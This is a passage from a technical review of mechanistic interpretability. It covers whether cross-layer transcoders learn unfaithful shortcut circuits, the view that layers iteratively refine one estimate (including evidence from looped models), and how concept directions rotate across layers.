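The path lengths come from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an analogy that the model completes with "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces this chain with latents at layer 1 that write to many layers. A single node removes the risk that one missing latent in the chain will cut the path back to the input.

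But in the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph leaves this out, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the model itself works this way. In that case, Copenhagen at a late layer would be partly an effect of Denmark, not just a continuation of one early event.

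### Crediting an early latent with later work

Lindsey and colleagues had warned of this when they introduced crosscoders, and it has become the main objection to CLTs. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated the problem in a network whose weights they set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it has to detect whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first MLP has four neurons:

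e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second MLP has one neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

A CLT trained on the 16 possible inputs rebuilt both MLPs perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure it used no latents in the second layer. Four of its first-layer latents each activated on one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes, and four more activated on a pair whose members match. Together they wrote the final answer straight into the second MLP's output, which turned a two-step computation into a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder can't take this shortcut, and its second-layer latents learned to read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

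We can see the difference by changing e between the layers. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both e and g are 1, and so is the answer. If we set e to zero after the first MLP has written it, the network's answer changes to 0, but the CLT still writes 1 because its latents read only the original inputs.

The training loss encourages such shortcuts because writing to another layer adds less to the penalty if an already active latent does it than if a new one does. With c = 1 in the penalty, an active latent with z = 1 and one decoder vector of length 1 has a penalty of 0.76λ. Giving it a second decoder vector of length 1, for a later layer, raises the penalty by 0.13λ, to 0.89λ. Using a second latent at that later layer instead would raise the total by 0.76λ, to 1.52λ.

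The same thing happens in the two-coordinate example if one MLP writes the first coordinate and a later MLP writes the second. A CLT with one latent for both writes has a penalty of 0.81λ, compared with 1.26λ for two latents. On ordinary inputs, it reconstructs the original and the variant equally well. For the variant, it wrongly attributes to the early latent 0.55 that comes from the earlier sentence. For the original, it correctly predicts that both coordinates disappear without the early computation. But if we erase the first coordinate after the early MLP has written it, the original network adds nothing, while the CLT still adds 0.55.

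This also complicates steering. Suppose the concept is absent, and we add both of the latent's decoder vectors at their layers during a normal run. The variant reaches (1, 0.55), as intended. The original reaches (1, 1.10), because its later MLP responds to the first vector and adds a second 0.55. Ameisen and colleagues warn about this double counting and avoid it by computing the edited MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers, so knock-on effects can appear only after that range.

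Lange and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when an effect starts a new feature. If one layer writes a direction that is largely perpendicular to what a later layer produces from it, the first direction is a separate intermediate feature. By this rule, the original two-coordinate network contains two features, since (1, 0) and (0, 0.55) are perpendicular. However, the rule assumes that a feature keeps its direction. The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on a single MLP suggested that MLPs pass on many features along a new axis, and the rule would count each of those as new. The causal view therefore has to be combined with one of the geometric views to settle some cases.

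### Does it happen in language models?

On GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that CLTs often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained to match had similar numbers at every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from layers 0 and 1, while those in the per-layer graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because different groups trained the CLTs and the per-layer transcoders.

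Their most detailed case is the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains late latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with latents for forms of "sell". In a test on new text, the verb latents fired on 11 of 20 prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling", and in a made-up licence it shifted the predictions from the present tense to participles such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT graph has no counterpart to these latents and suggests pure memorisation. That account looks incomplete, because the steering result shows that the direction affects the model's predictions well beyond this licence. Lange and colleagues concede that, without knowing the true circuit, they can't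 rule out that the CLT is right and the intermediate step is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

A newer and larger replication, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. For each token, it kept the 360 strongest latents in the whole model, and training determined how they were divided among the layers. The last layer averaged 0.9 latents, compared with 10 for an equal share, and earlier latents rebuilt part of the late layers' outputs, which fits the objection. But the largest share went to the middle of the network, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, and not to the first layer as in GPT-2. The middle layers were also the hardest to reconstruct. So late work does move to earlier latents in this model, but the computation isn't concentrated in the first layers.

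An earlier replication, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Previous work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Some of the CLT's latents promoted large numbers, but several of the most influential hardly responded to the starting year. Others covered only a narrow range, and one contributed only when the starting year was 11. These latents look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons do. However, Goodfire selected them from a single prompt, which may have favoured narrow ones.

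### How far the diagrams predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested their diagrams by removing every latent in turn on 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another, computed from the diagram, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is encouraging, but only the indirect effects really test the diagram. Direct effects are almost bound to agree because the edit inserts the same vectors used to compute the diagram's arrows.

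A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, and their errors built up slightly faster. Neither kind is reliable across many layers, where the predictions based on a node with lasting effects are boldest.

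*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most latents in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had no effect when removed alone. On average, only about 185 latents had any effect in Gemma and 255 in Llama. Several latents apparently have the same role, and Ameisen and colleagues group such latents by hand into "supernodes". A CLT can thus split one computation among several nodes, as well as merge several computations into one.

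*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally beat per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used their own open-source library to reach replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder worked about equally well as replacements for the MLPs in an image model.

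High scores mean that latents carry most of the influence in the diagram, but not that their later writes have the right causes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say it is an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in the model. One hypothesis is that part of each MLP acts linearly and passes features on. If so, a per-layer transcoder with an extra linear path around its latents should do about as well as a CLT. On GPT-2, this extra path lowered the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because the linear path may also have passed on errors from earlier layers. In another experiment, each latent had to write along the same direction at every layer, and only the strength could vary. This did no better than a design that performed about as well as per-layer transcoders.

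### Replies to the objection

The per-layer graphs that expose a CLT's shortcuts may themselves be wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained single-layer transcoders on a network that only takes the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent that recognised this input and wrote out the answer, even though the network treats that input like any other. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested how closely six sets of per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 match the MLPs' responses to small changes. In late layers, the transcoders did worse than a selection of the model's own neurons.

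Still, Olah notes that a per-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, because it must reproduce the true state after every step. A CLT must also reproduce every MLP's output, but it is less constrained because its latents can do so without reading the states in between. Olah proposes penalising the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, so that the two respond alike to small changes in input as well as giving the same output. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising latent.

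Another reply, from a commenter on the post by Lange and colleagues, is that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. The commenter suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues answered that two circuits can agree on every input and still compute the result differently, as two methods of multiplication do. The commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour. But a feature's identity depends on which computation produced the signal, so judging it requires the stricter standard that the mechanisms match.

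Lange and colleagues suggest that the most promising remedy is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of their joint length. Another commenter had tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. The tanh may be part of the reason. In the earlier calculation, this change would raise the penalty for the latent with two decoder vectors from 0.89λ to 0.96λ, still far below the 1.52λ for two latents.

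They also suggest letting each latent write only to nearby layers, for example the next five. This would rule out the longest jumps, and training would take much less compute. It would still reduce the 13 nodes in the hypothetical example to three, since those features span only five layers. But it would still allow the shortcut in the toy network, which has only two layers.

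## The view that layers keep improving one estimate

On the causal view, two detectors of French text are two features, even if the second only catches cases that the first missed. On a fifth view, they are one feature because both estimate the same thing. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature is still about tomorrow's temperature after new readings move it from 17 to 19 degrees. Similarly, successive layers could keep revising one estimate of whether a text is in French, or of what the next token will be. The direction that carries the estimate may change as the estimate improves, but the quantity being estimated stays the same.

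Researchers call this view iterative inference. It counts some signals as the same feature even though the other criteria count them as different. In the complaint example, the layer 8 and layer 20 directions fire on different inputs and come from different computations, but both estimate whether the sentence is a complaint, and the layer 20 estimate is better.

### One target, several estimates

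The idea began with image classifiers. Residual networks, whose blocks add their output to their input as transformer layers do, usually still worked after losing a block, and a 110-layer one even tolerated some shuffling of its blocks. This did not fit the usual view in 2016, which was that each layer builds a more abstract representation from the last one, such as shapes from edges and objects from shapes. On that view, removing a layer should ruin the next layer's input. That happened in VGG, a network without skip connections, where removing any layer raised the error on a ten-class task to about 90%, the level of random guessing.

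Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained this by dividing such networks into stages. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks refine it. A new level of representation begins only at the next stage, where the network changes the number of dimensions. They describe the blocks within a stage as preserving feature identity, and they define what that means. Let a_i^k be the value of unit i after block k, and A_i the value towards which it is converging. The unit keeps its identity if, averaged over inputs,

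E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0.

Every block gives an unbiased estimate of the same target, so what it adds to the unit must average to zero.

A block can improve an estimate by combining it with a new one. Suppose the old estimate has an error variance of 4, and the block computes a new estimate with an independent error of variance 1. The best weighted average gives the old estimate a weight of 0.2 and the new one a weight of 0.8, which reduces the error variance to 0.8, lower than that of either estimate. Greff and colleagues used this rule to derive the gates of highway networks, which are related to residual networks but learn how much of the old state to keep.

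They tested the condition on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 images. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the blocks underestimated the target.

This test is weaker than it sounds. The condition compares only averages, so two unrelated features with the same average value satisfy it. If the target is the stage's final output, the spread would also shrink in a network whose blocks added random numbers, because fewer additions remain after each block. A stricter test would require the estimates to be right on average for each value of the target.

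Greff and colleagues also reproduce images of what one filter responds to. In the first block of a stage, six of the nine image patches that activated it most showed highlights on shiny surfaces, and three showed light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights. Yun and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in BERT's factor for "left", which could mean that the direction came to stand for something else. On the iterative view, the filter was estimating "highlight" from the start, and later blocks corrected its mistaken responses to light sources.

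### Steps down the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason why training might produce refinement. Let ℒ(h) be the loss when the final classifier reads the state h directly. A block adds F(h), and to first order

ℒ(h + F(h)) ≈ ℒ(h) + F(h)·∇ℒ(h).

The gradient ∇ℒ(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If it has length 2, and the block adds a vector of length 0.1 at a cosine of −0.5 to it, the loss changes by 2 × 0.1 × (−0.5), or −0.1. Repeating the step for every block from i to the last gives

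ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_i) + Σ_{j=i}^{L−1} F_j(h_j)·∇ℒ(h_j).

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours blocks whose output has a negative inner product with the gradient. Each such block acts like a small step of gradient descent, except that it changes the state instead of the weights.

The approximation holds only for small updates. Training also lowers the sum as a whole, without necessarily lowering each term. One block could write "spider" along a direction that doesn't affect the classifier, which gives an inner product of zero, and a later block could turn "spider" into "8". The entire improvement would then appear in the later block's term. So the derivation shows that refinement is one easy way to reduce the loss, but it doesn't rule out blocks that prepare something for later blocks to use.

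Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between block outputs and the gradient of the loss in four kinds of residual network trained on small images. The cosine was negative for every block, and more negative for higher blocks. But in networks that change dimension between stages, the classifier can't be applied to the early states, so the gradient at those states has to pass through the later blocks. A negative cosine there shows only that a block's output helps, possibly only after later blocks process it.

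Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that early blocks behave differently from later ones. In two of the four networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, and removing them was catastrophic. Most later blocks changed the state little and could be removed with minimal effect. The contrast was milder in the other two networks, which have extra layers outside the blocks that can do some of the early work. The researchers conclude that early blocks mainly learn new representations and later ones mainly refine them.

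A strictly iterative procedure applies the same function repeatedly, so researchers ran the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times. This made the activations explode, so the researchers scaled down the block's output. Accuracy then rose from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, those within 10 percentage points of being classified differently, but the loss on the test set got worse.

They then trained networks that share one set of weights among most blocks of each stage. This worked badly until each repetition got its own normalisation settings. The 110-layer version then had an error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary network with about as many weights and 6.13% for a 110-layer network without sharing. The later blocks apparently do much of their work, but not all of it, by repeating one operation.

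### Deleting layers, swapping layers and stages of inference

A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so nothing in the architecture marks where one stage might end. Belrose and colleagues deleted a transformer's layers one at a time and found that the first was crucial, but deleting any other barely changed the model's predictions.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of these layers matters little.

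Robustness to deleting or swapping layers is consistent with the layers refining one estimate, but layers that do entirely separate things could also produce it. Suppose each of 40 layers handles a different 2.5% of tokens, adds nothing for the rest, and never uses another layer's output. No two layers would be estimating the same thing, but deleting any one layer would still leave 97.5% of the predictions unchanged, and swapping two layers would change none of them.

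Lad and colleagues propose that layers work in four stages, combining refinement with specialised work. They based this on measurements of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, from five model families.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning from context | Rising probe accuracy, but little progress towards the next token |
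| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens; a narrowing prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that have become noise | Neurons that suppress particular tokens; larger MLP outputs |

The boundary between the second and third stages matters most for this view. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes did best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still spread its prediction over many tokens. These models therefore represent the word's meaning long before they settle on a next token. The middle layers may be refining something, but the logit lens shows little refinement of the prediction there.

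The evidence for a shared estimate is stronger in the later stages. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing", using 32 neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens. Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single ones, and sometimes better than the model's own top choice, as one would expect if each neuron supplied a noisy estimate. Running a block of five layers twice also made predictions more confident when the block came from the second half of the model. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth improved benchmark scores. But the boundaries between stages are approximate, one layer may belong to several stages, and individual tokens may not follow the same sequence.

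### Correcting an estimate or adding a vote

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. The change was considerable when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second. The second-half layers were just as important for the current prediction, but had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. From about the same midpoint, the logit lens readouts began to approach the final prediction. They conclude that the second half refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for later use.

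They also tested whether harder problems need deeper computation, but neither the difficulty of a maths problem nor the number of steps in a factual question shifted the important layers deeper. They then fitted linear maps from every layer of a small Qwen model to every layer of a larger one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth in Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning. Still, models sometimes seem to compute in steps, as the "spider" swaps in the Claude models suggested.

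A layer could "refine the prediction" in two ways. It might read the current estimate and correct its errors, or it might add its own estimate without using the existing one, so that summing the layers' estimates averages out their errors. Layers in the second half of the network seem closer to the second description, since they hardly respond when an earlier layer is missing.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing three possibilities: layers that build on one another's abstractions, layers that follow a smooth path towards the answer, and layers whose outputs combine like votes. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the representations of 99.6% of tokens turned by similar small angles at every middle layer, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. These steps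 were smaller in deeper models. Liu and colleagues argue that if layers built up abstractions, simple tokens would stop changing early, and extra layers would add new steps instead of shrinking the old ones. Updates from neighbouring layers pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path either.

The last two possibilities also predict different gains from extra depth. If each of ℓ voting layers contributes an independent error of about 1/ℓ, the errors partly cancel and total about √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part due to limited depth is proportional to 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each well-trained layer makes an error of only about 1/ℓ², so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth would therefore halve it for voting layers and divide it by eight for a smooth path.

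Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models of many sizes, and got an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to the value expected from voting. They also trained small networks to imitate a deeper one. The exponent approached 3 when the deeper network's layers all had the same weights, and stayed near 1 when their weights were independent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same exponent.

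Pure voting probably isn't a complete explanation either. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites several findings of self-repair in transformers, where later layers correct or reduce the errors of earlier ones. Layers couldn't do this if each one added its vote without using the running total.

Liu and colleagues allow for groups of layers with different jobs, with voting inside each group. This resembles Greff and colleagues' proposal for image networks, except that training sets the boundaries between groups instead of a change of dimension. The iterative view then unites features within a group but not automatically across groups. Whether a layer corrects or votes doesn't matter for this criterion, because both kinds of layer estimate the same quantity. On the causal view, each independent vote would be a separate feature.

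### What smooth convergence can hide

The most familiar evidence for iterative inference is that lens readouts approach the final prediction layer by layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine" in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* The top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

A lens trained separately for each layer would improve with depth in almost any network. For example, suppose an image classifier computes edges, then curves, then eyes, then faces. A lens trained on the face layer will predict "person" better than one trained on the edge layer, because a face is better evidence for a person than an edge is, even though no layer has refined an earlier estimate of "person". The early guesses may also come from the lens rather than the network, because a trained lens that can't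 extract anything useful from a state does best by predicting common tokens. Using the same readout at every layer is a better test of whether the layers refine one estimate. The logit lens does this, and the tuned lens comes close when a translator trained for one layer still works at another.

Even a single readout can converge without refinement, because the final state is a running total. Suppose n layers each add a vector of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the total after k layers and the final total is √(k/n), which is 0.5 after a quarter of the layers, 0.71 after half and 0.87 after three quarters. Each layer's vector is unrelated to the others, and the total approaches its final value only because fewer vectors remain to be added. Averaging over prompts can also make sudden convergence look gradual, as it can with a crosscoder's decoder norms.

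Whether the layers seem to be improving an estimate also depends on how closeness to the final state is measured. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared intermediate states in six language models with their own final states and with final states from other contexts. A state could turn towards its own final state, and that final state could rank higher among the alternatives, while the distance between the two hardly changed. For example, suppose the final state has length 10. If an intermediate state goes from length 1 and perpendicular to the final state to length 2 at a cosine of 0.8, its distance from the final state only falls from 10.0 to 8.5.

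We learn more by changing the estimate than by only observing it. Suppose the right value is 1, the current estimate is 0.6, and each layer halves the remaining error. The next three values are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If we first lower the estimate to 0.2, the next three values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so the difference between the changed and original estimates shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05. Layers that add fixed amounts regardless of the current value would leave the difference at 0.4.

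### Looped models

Looped language models run the same block of layers several times before producing an output. The same weights read the state at the start of every pass, so each pass has to leave its results in a form those weights can read. If the direction for French turned by 90 degrees between passes, the input weights that detected it on one pass would not detect it on the next. This suggests that a looped model keeps its estimates in a single format.

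In many looped models, the state settles as the passes continue. In the model studied in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), the KL divergence between the predictions of successive passes fell from 0.39 at the second pass to 0.00054 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. The state had reached a fixed point, where another pass left it practically unchanged. The median token settled by about the sixth pass, but roughly one in ten needed all eight, the average number used in training. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens also settle at different times in Huginn, a looped model with four layers in its loop, and that later words sometimes settle before earlier ones.

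Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, followed the state inside the loop. Three of their four models settled quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting for 128 passes. In the models that settled, each layer had its own fixed point. For example, the state after the loop's second layer was the same on every pass but differed from the state after the third. The state therefore repeats a fixed cycle, and whether it appears to stay the same can depend on whether we compare layers within a pass or passes at one layer.

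Each pass also went through stages much like those an ordinary model goes through from its first layer to its last. In Ouro's later passes, the early layers changed the state so that the logit lens could no longer decode a prediction from it, and the later layers made it decodable again. So even with shared weights, the model didn't simply improve one decodable prediction at every step.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, saw something similar when they ran Huginn for 16 passes on 100 arithmetic questions. The rank of the model's eventual answer jumped up and down within every pass. After the loop's first three layers, the logit lens often showed numbers, but after the fourth it showed unrelated words such as "friendships". When they put the same fourth-layer state through the model's own output layers before reading it, they got digits. Measured at the same layer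 in each pass, the answer's rank improved quickly over the first few passes. Huginn seems to refine its estimate from one pass to the next but change the estimate's format within each pass.

Settling doesn't prove that a model is estimating anything. Blayney and colleagues also tested models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and most of those that received the original input again on every pass settled too. One type without this repeated input seemed to settle when measured by cosine similarity, but only because its state kept growing, so each pass changed its direction less. Better evidence of refinement comes from the trained model Huginn, where probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions improved over about the first ten passes and then levelled off.

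Once a looped transformer's state stops changing, it is also trivially easy to find features that stay the same across layers. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) points out that after the state reaches this fixed point, any feature dictionary gives the same latents on every pass because it receives the same input. That agreement is not evidence about the passes that produced the answer. The 64 looped transformers in the study all reached perfect accuracy on problems like those in training, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0 to 100%. Comparing passes after convergence couldn't distinguish the models that did well on longer problems from those that did badly. Testing whether a feature keeps its identity while the model works requires comparing passes before the state settles.

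### Features other than the prediction

Training gives the model a target for the next token, but not for a feature such as "this text is in French". The gradient argument applies to such a feature only to the extent that a better estimate of the language improves the prediction. Greff and colleagues define a feature's target as the value it converges towards. That is a poor choice for features that fade, such as the word meanings that Lad and colleagues could read best in the middle layers, because the model's best estimate would count as an error when compared with the faint signal at the last layer.

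The property itself is a better target. The signal is then right if the text is in French and wrong if it isn't, which fits Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. Two signals count as one feature if the same facts would make both right. This relation is transitive and needs no threshold for angles.

It also keeps a feature separate from whatever follows from it. "Mars" makes "red" more likely, but it is a different feature rather than an early estimate of "red", because the two are right under different conditions. If the question is how many moons Mars has, "Mars" is still the right intermediate concept, but "red" is the wrong answer.

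The difficulty is establishing what a signal is about. The layer 8 direction in the complaint example could be a poor estimate of "complaint" or a perfect estimate of "blunt complaint", and its firing pattern fits both. The way later layers use the direction gives some evidence. If the components that respond to complaints in general read the early and late signals in the same way, "complaint" is more plausible. If some component treats blunt complaints differently from ironic ones, that supports "blunt complaint". Like the firing-pattern view, this criterion can't distinguish properties that necessarily occur together, such as being even and ending in an even digit.

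On this view, both networks in the two-coordinate example contain one feature, provided that (1, 0) and (1, 0.55) both stand for the concept. But only the variant improves its estimate, because the original layer copies the first coordinate's noise along with its signal. If the variant's two coordinates have independent noise of equal size, the best combined estimate has an error variance 23% lower than that of the first coordinate alone.

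## Do concept directions turn with depth?

Only the first of the five views requires a feature to keep one direction at every layer. Crosscoder decoders drift with depth, but that drift partly depends on how training groups activity into latents. A more direct method is to choose a concept in advance, estimate its direction separately at each layer, and measure the angles between these directions.

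### From the start of a zone to its end

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, did this for 17 concepts, including sarcasm, negation and urgency, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. (The figures here are from the second version, of August 2026, which corrects much of the first.) For each concept he used about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one expressing the concept and one not. Let m₊ and m₋ be the mean states of the two groups at layer l, taken at each passage's last token. The concept's direction at that layer is

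u_l = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.

The separation score is the distance between the two means divided by the typical spread within the groups. It rises and falls with depth, and Henry splits the network into zones at the low points between peaks. Each zone contains one peak, and every layer belongs to a zone. On average, a concept has 2.2 zones in a model.

His main measure is the absolute cosine between the direction at a zone's first layer and the direction at its last. The mean over all 493 combinations of model and concept was 0.285, or an angle of 73 degrees. In 15% of the combinations, the cosine was below 0.1, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B, so concept directions turned considerably in every model.

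The mean cosine depends on the settings used to find the zones, because wider zones give the direction more layers in which to turn and so have lower cosines (r = −0.53). The largest change within a single layer hardly depends on zone width, so it is safer evidence that directions turn. It averaged 0.380 on a scale of 1 − |cos|, equivalent to an absolute cosine of 0.62. Taking absolute values hides reversals, since a direction that flipped by 180 degrees would count as unchanged.

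### How much of the turn is noise

Two estimates of the same direction never agree perfectly, so even a fixed direction would appear to turn a little. Henry measured this disagreement by splitting each concept's pairs in half and estimating the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970.

With smaller samples, two estimates of the same concept direction can agree much less. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for 1,036 concepts from generated stories. With eight stories for the concept and eight for its opposite, two independent estimates had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47, although the directions already separated new stories well. With 500 stories on each side, the cosine was above 0.99. A probe can therefore classify accurately while pointing in a partly random direction,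 and a study with few examples could find a large turn between layers even if the concept's direction stayed the same. Even 250 pairs were too few for Gemma 2 2B, where Henry's two estimates had a cosine of 0.760, and he treats his results for that model family as uninformative.

Henry also acknowledges that 0.970 isn't quite the right comparison, because he measured it at the peak of a zone, where the concept is clearest, while the main measure also uses the first layer, where estimates are noisier. Still, the noise there would have to be extreme to explain the result. He models the expected cosine between two independent estimates from n pairs as 1/(1 + c/n), where c is larger for noisier concepts. If the direction never turned and the noise at the two layers were independent, a cosine of 0.285 between the layers would require two half-sample estimates at the first layer to have a cosine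 of only about 0.04.

That would mean almost no signal. The signal could be that weak at the bottom of the network, where the state at the last token may contain little information beyond the token itself. But 598 of the 1,091 zones start further up, so noise probably explains only part of the turn.

### What happens after a zone

The first version of the paper said that a direction stays stable from the end of its zone to the output. Henry has withdrawn this claim because he compared the direction at the end of each zone only with the direction one layer later. For the 493 zones that end at the last layer, he compared that layer with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. For the other 598, the mean cosine was 0.828, an angle of 34 degrees, and only about half exceeded 0.85. He calls the direction at the end of a zone "settled", which overstates the stability of something that still changes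 this much in one layer. These results don't show whether the direction persists to the output.

Henry estimates each layer's direction separately, so the method doesn't follow a signal through the network. The direction at layer 11 could come from a quite different computation than the one at layer 12.

### Removing the directions

To test whether the network's later states depend on these directions, Henry removed them with the projection

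h′ = h − (h·u)u.

Removing a concept's direction just after its zones reduced the separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The concept direction had a larger effect than any of the ten random ones in each of the 472 combinations he analysed. He had left out 21 combinations in which the removal didn't reduce separation, nearly all of them in the two smaller GPT-2 models, where removal often increased separation. He measured separation inside the network and didn't test whether the models' answers changed.

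A random direction is a weak baseline because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it hardly overlaps with anything. A harder test compares removing the concept at the layer just after a zone with removing it at the zone's peak. The later layer worked better in 341 of 493 combinations (69%), but later removal has an advantage because fewer layers remain to rebuild the concept.

Henry withdrew the claim that the layers after zones are special. In the first version, removing the direction at the end of a zone reduced separation by 32.5 percentage points more than removing it at another layer of similar depth. However, that control removed the direction at only one layer, while the main experiment removed it after every zone. When both used the same number of layers at similar depths, removing it after zones reduced separation more in only 263 of 493 cases (53%), no better than chance.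 Henry also withdrew claims that a model's size or type of attention predicts where the method works.

Another of his experiments is more relevant to whether a feature moves. In three models, he removed only the directions from earlier zones and then measured the concept after the last zone. Separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, and the average drop was 15% to 40%, depending on the model.

A partial fall can occur even when the later direction doesn't depend on the earlier ones. In the variant two-coordinate network, removing (1, 0) before the layer leaves (0, 0.55). The distance between the two mean states falls from 1.14 to 0.55, a drop of 52%, although the layer never used the first coordinate. In the original network, the distance falls to zero. Henry draws no conclusion about causes from this experiment. In a companion study of 28 models, he found that later zones depended on earlier ones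 in only 17.6% of the pairs he could test.

### One rotation for many concepts

Concept directions could turn separately, each for its own reason, or together, because a layer changes the coordinates of the whole residual stream. Oskin (2026) tested this in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, using 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. Concept directions in these models turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next.

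He then looked for a single rotation that would carry all of them. He fitted it to about 250,000 token states and did not use the concept directions at all. If the rows of X and Y hold the centred states before and after a layer, the best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ.

This rotation predicted the concept directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for predicting no change. It worked almost as well on other inputs.

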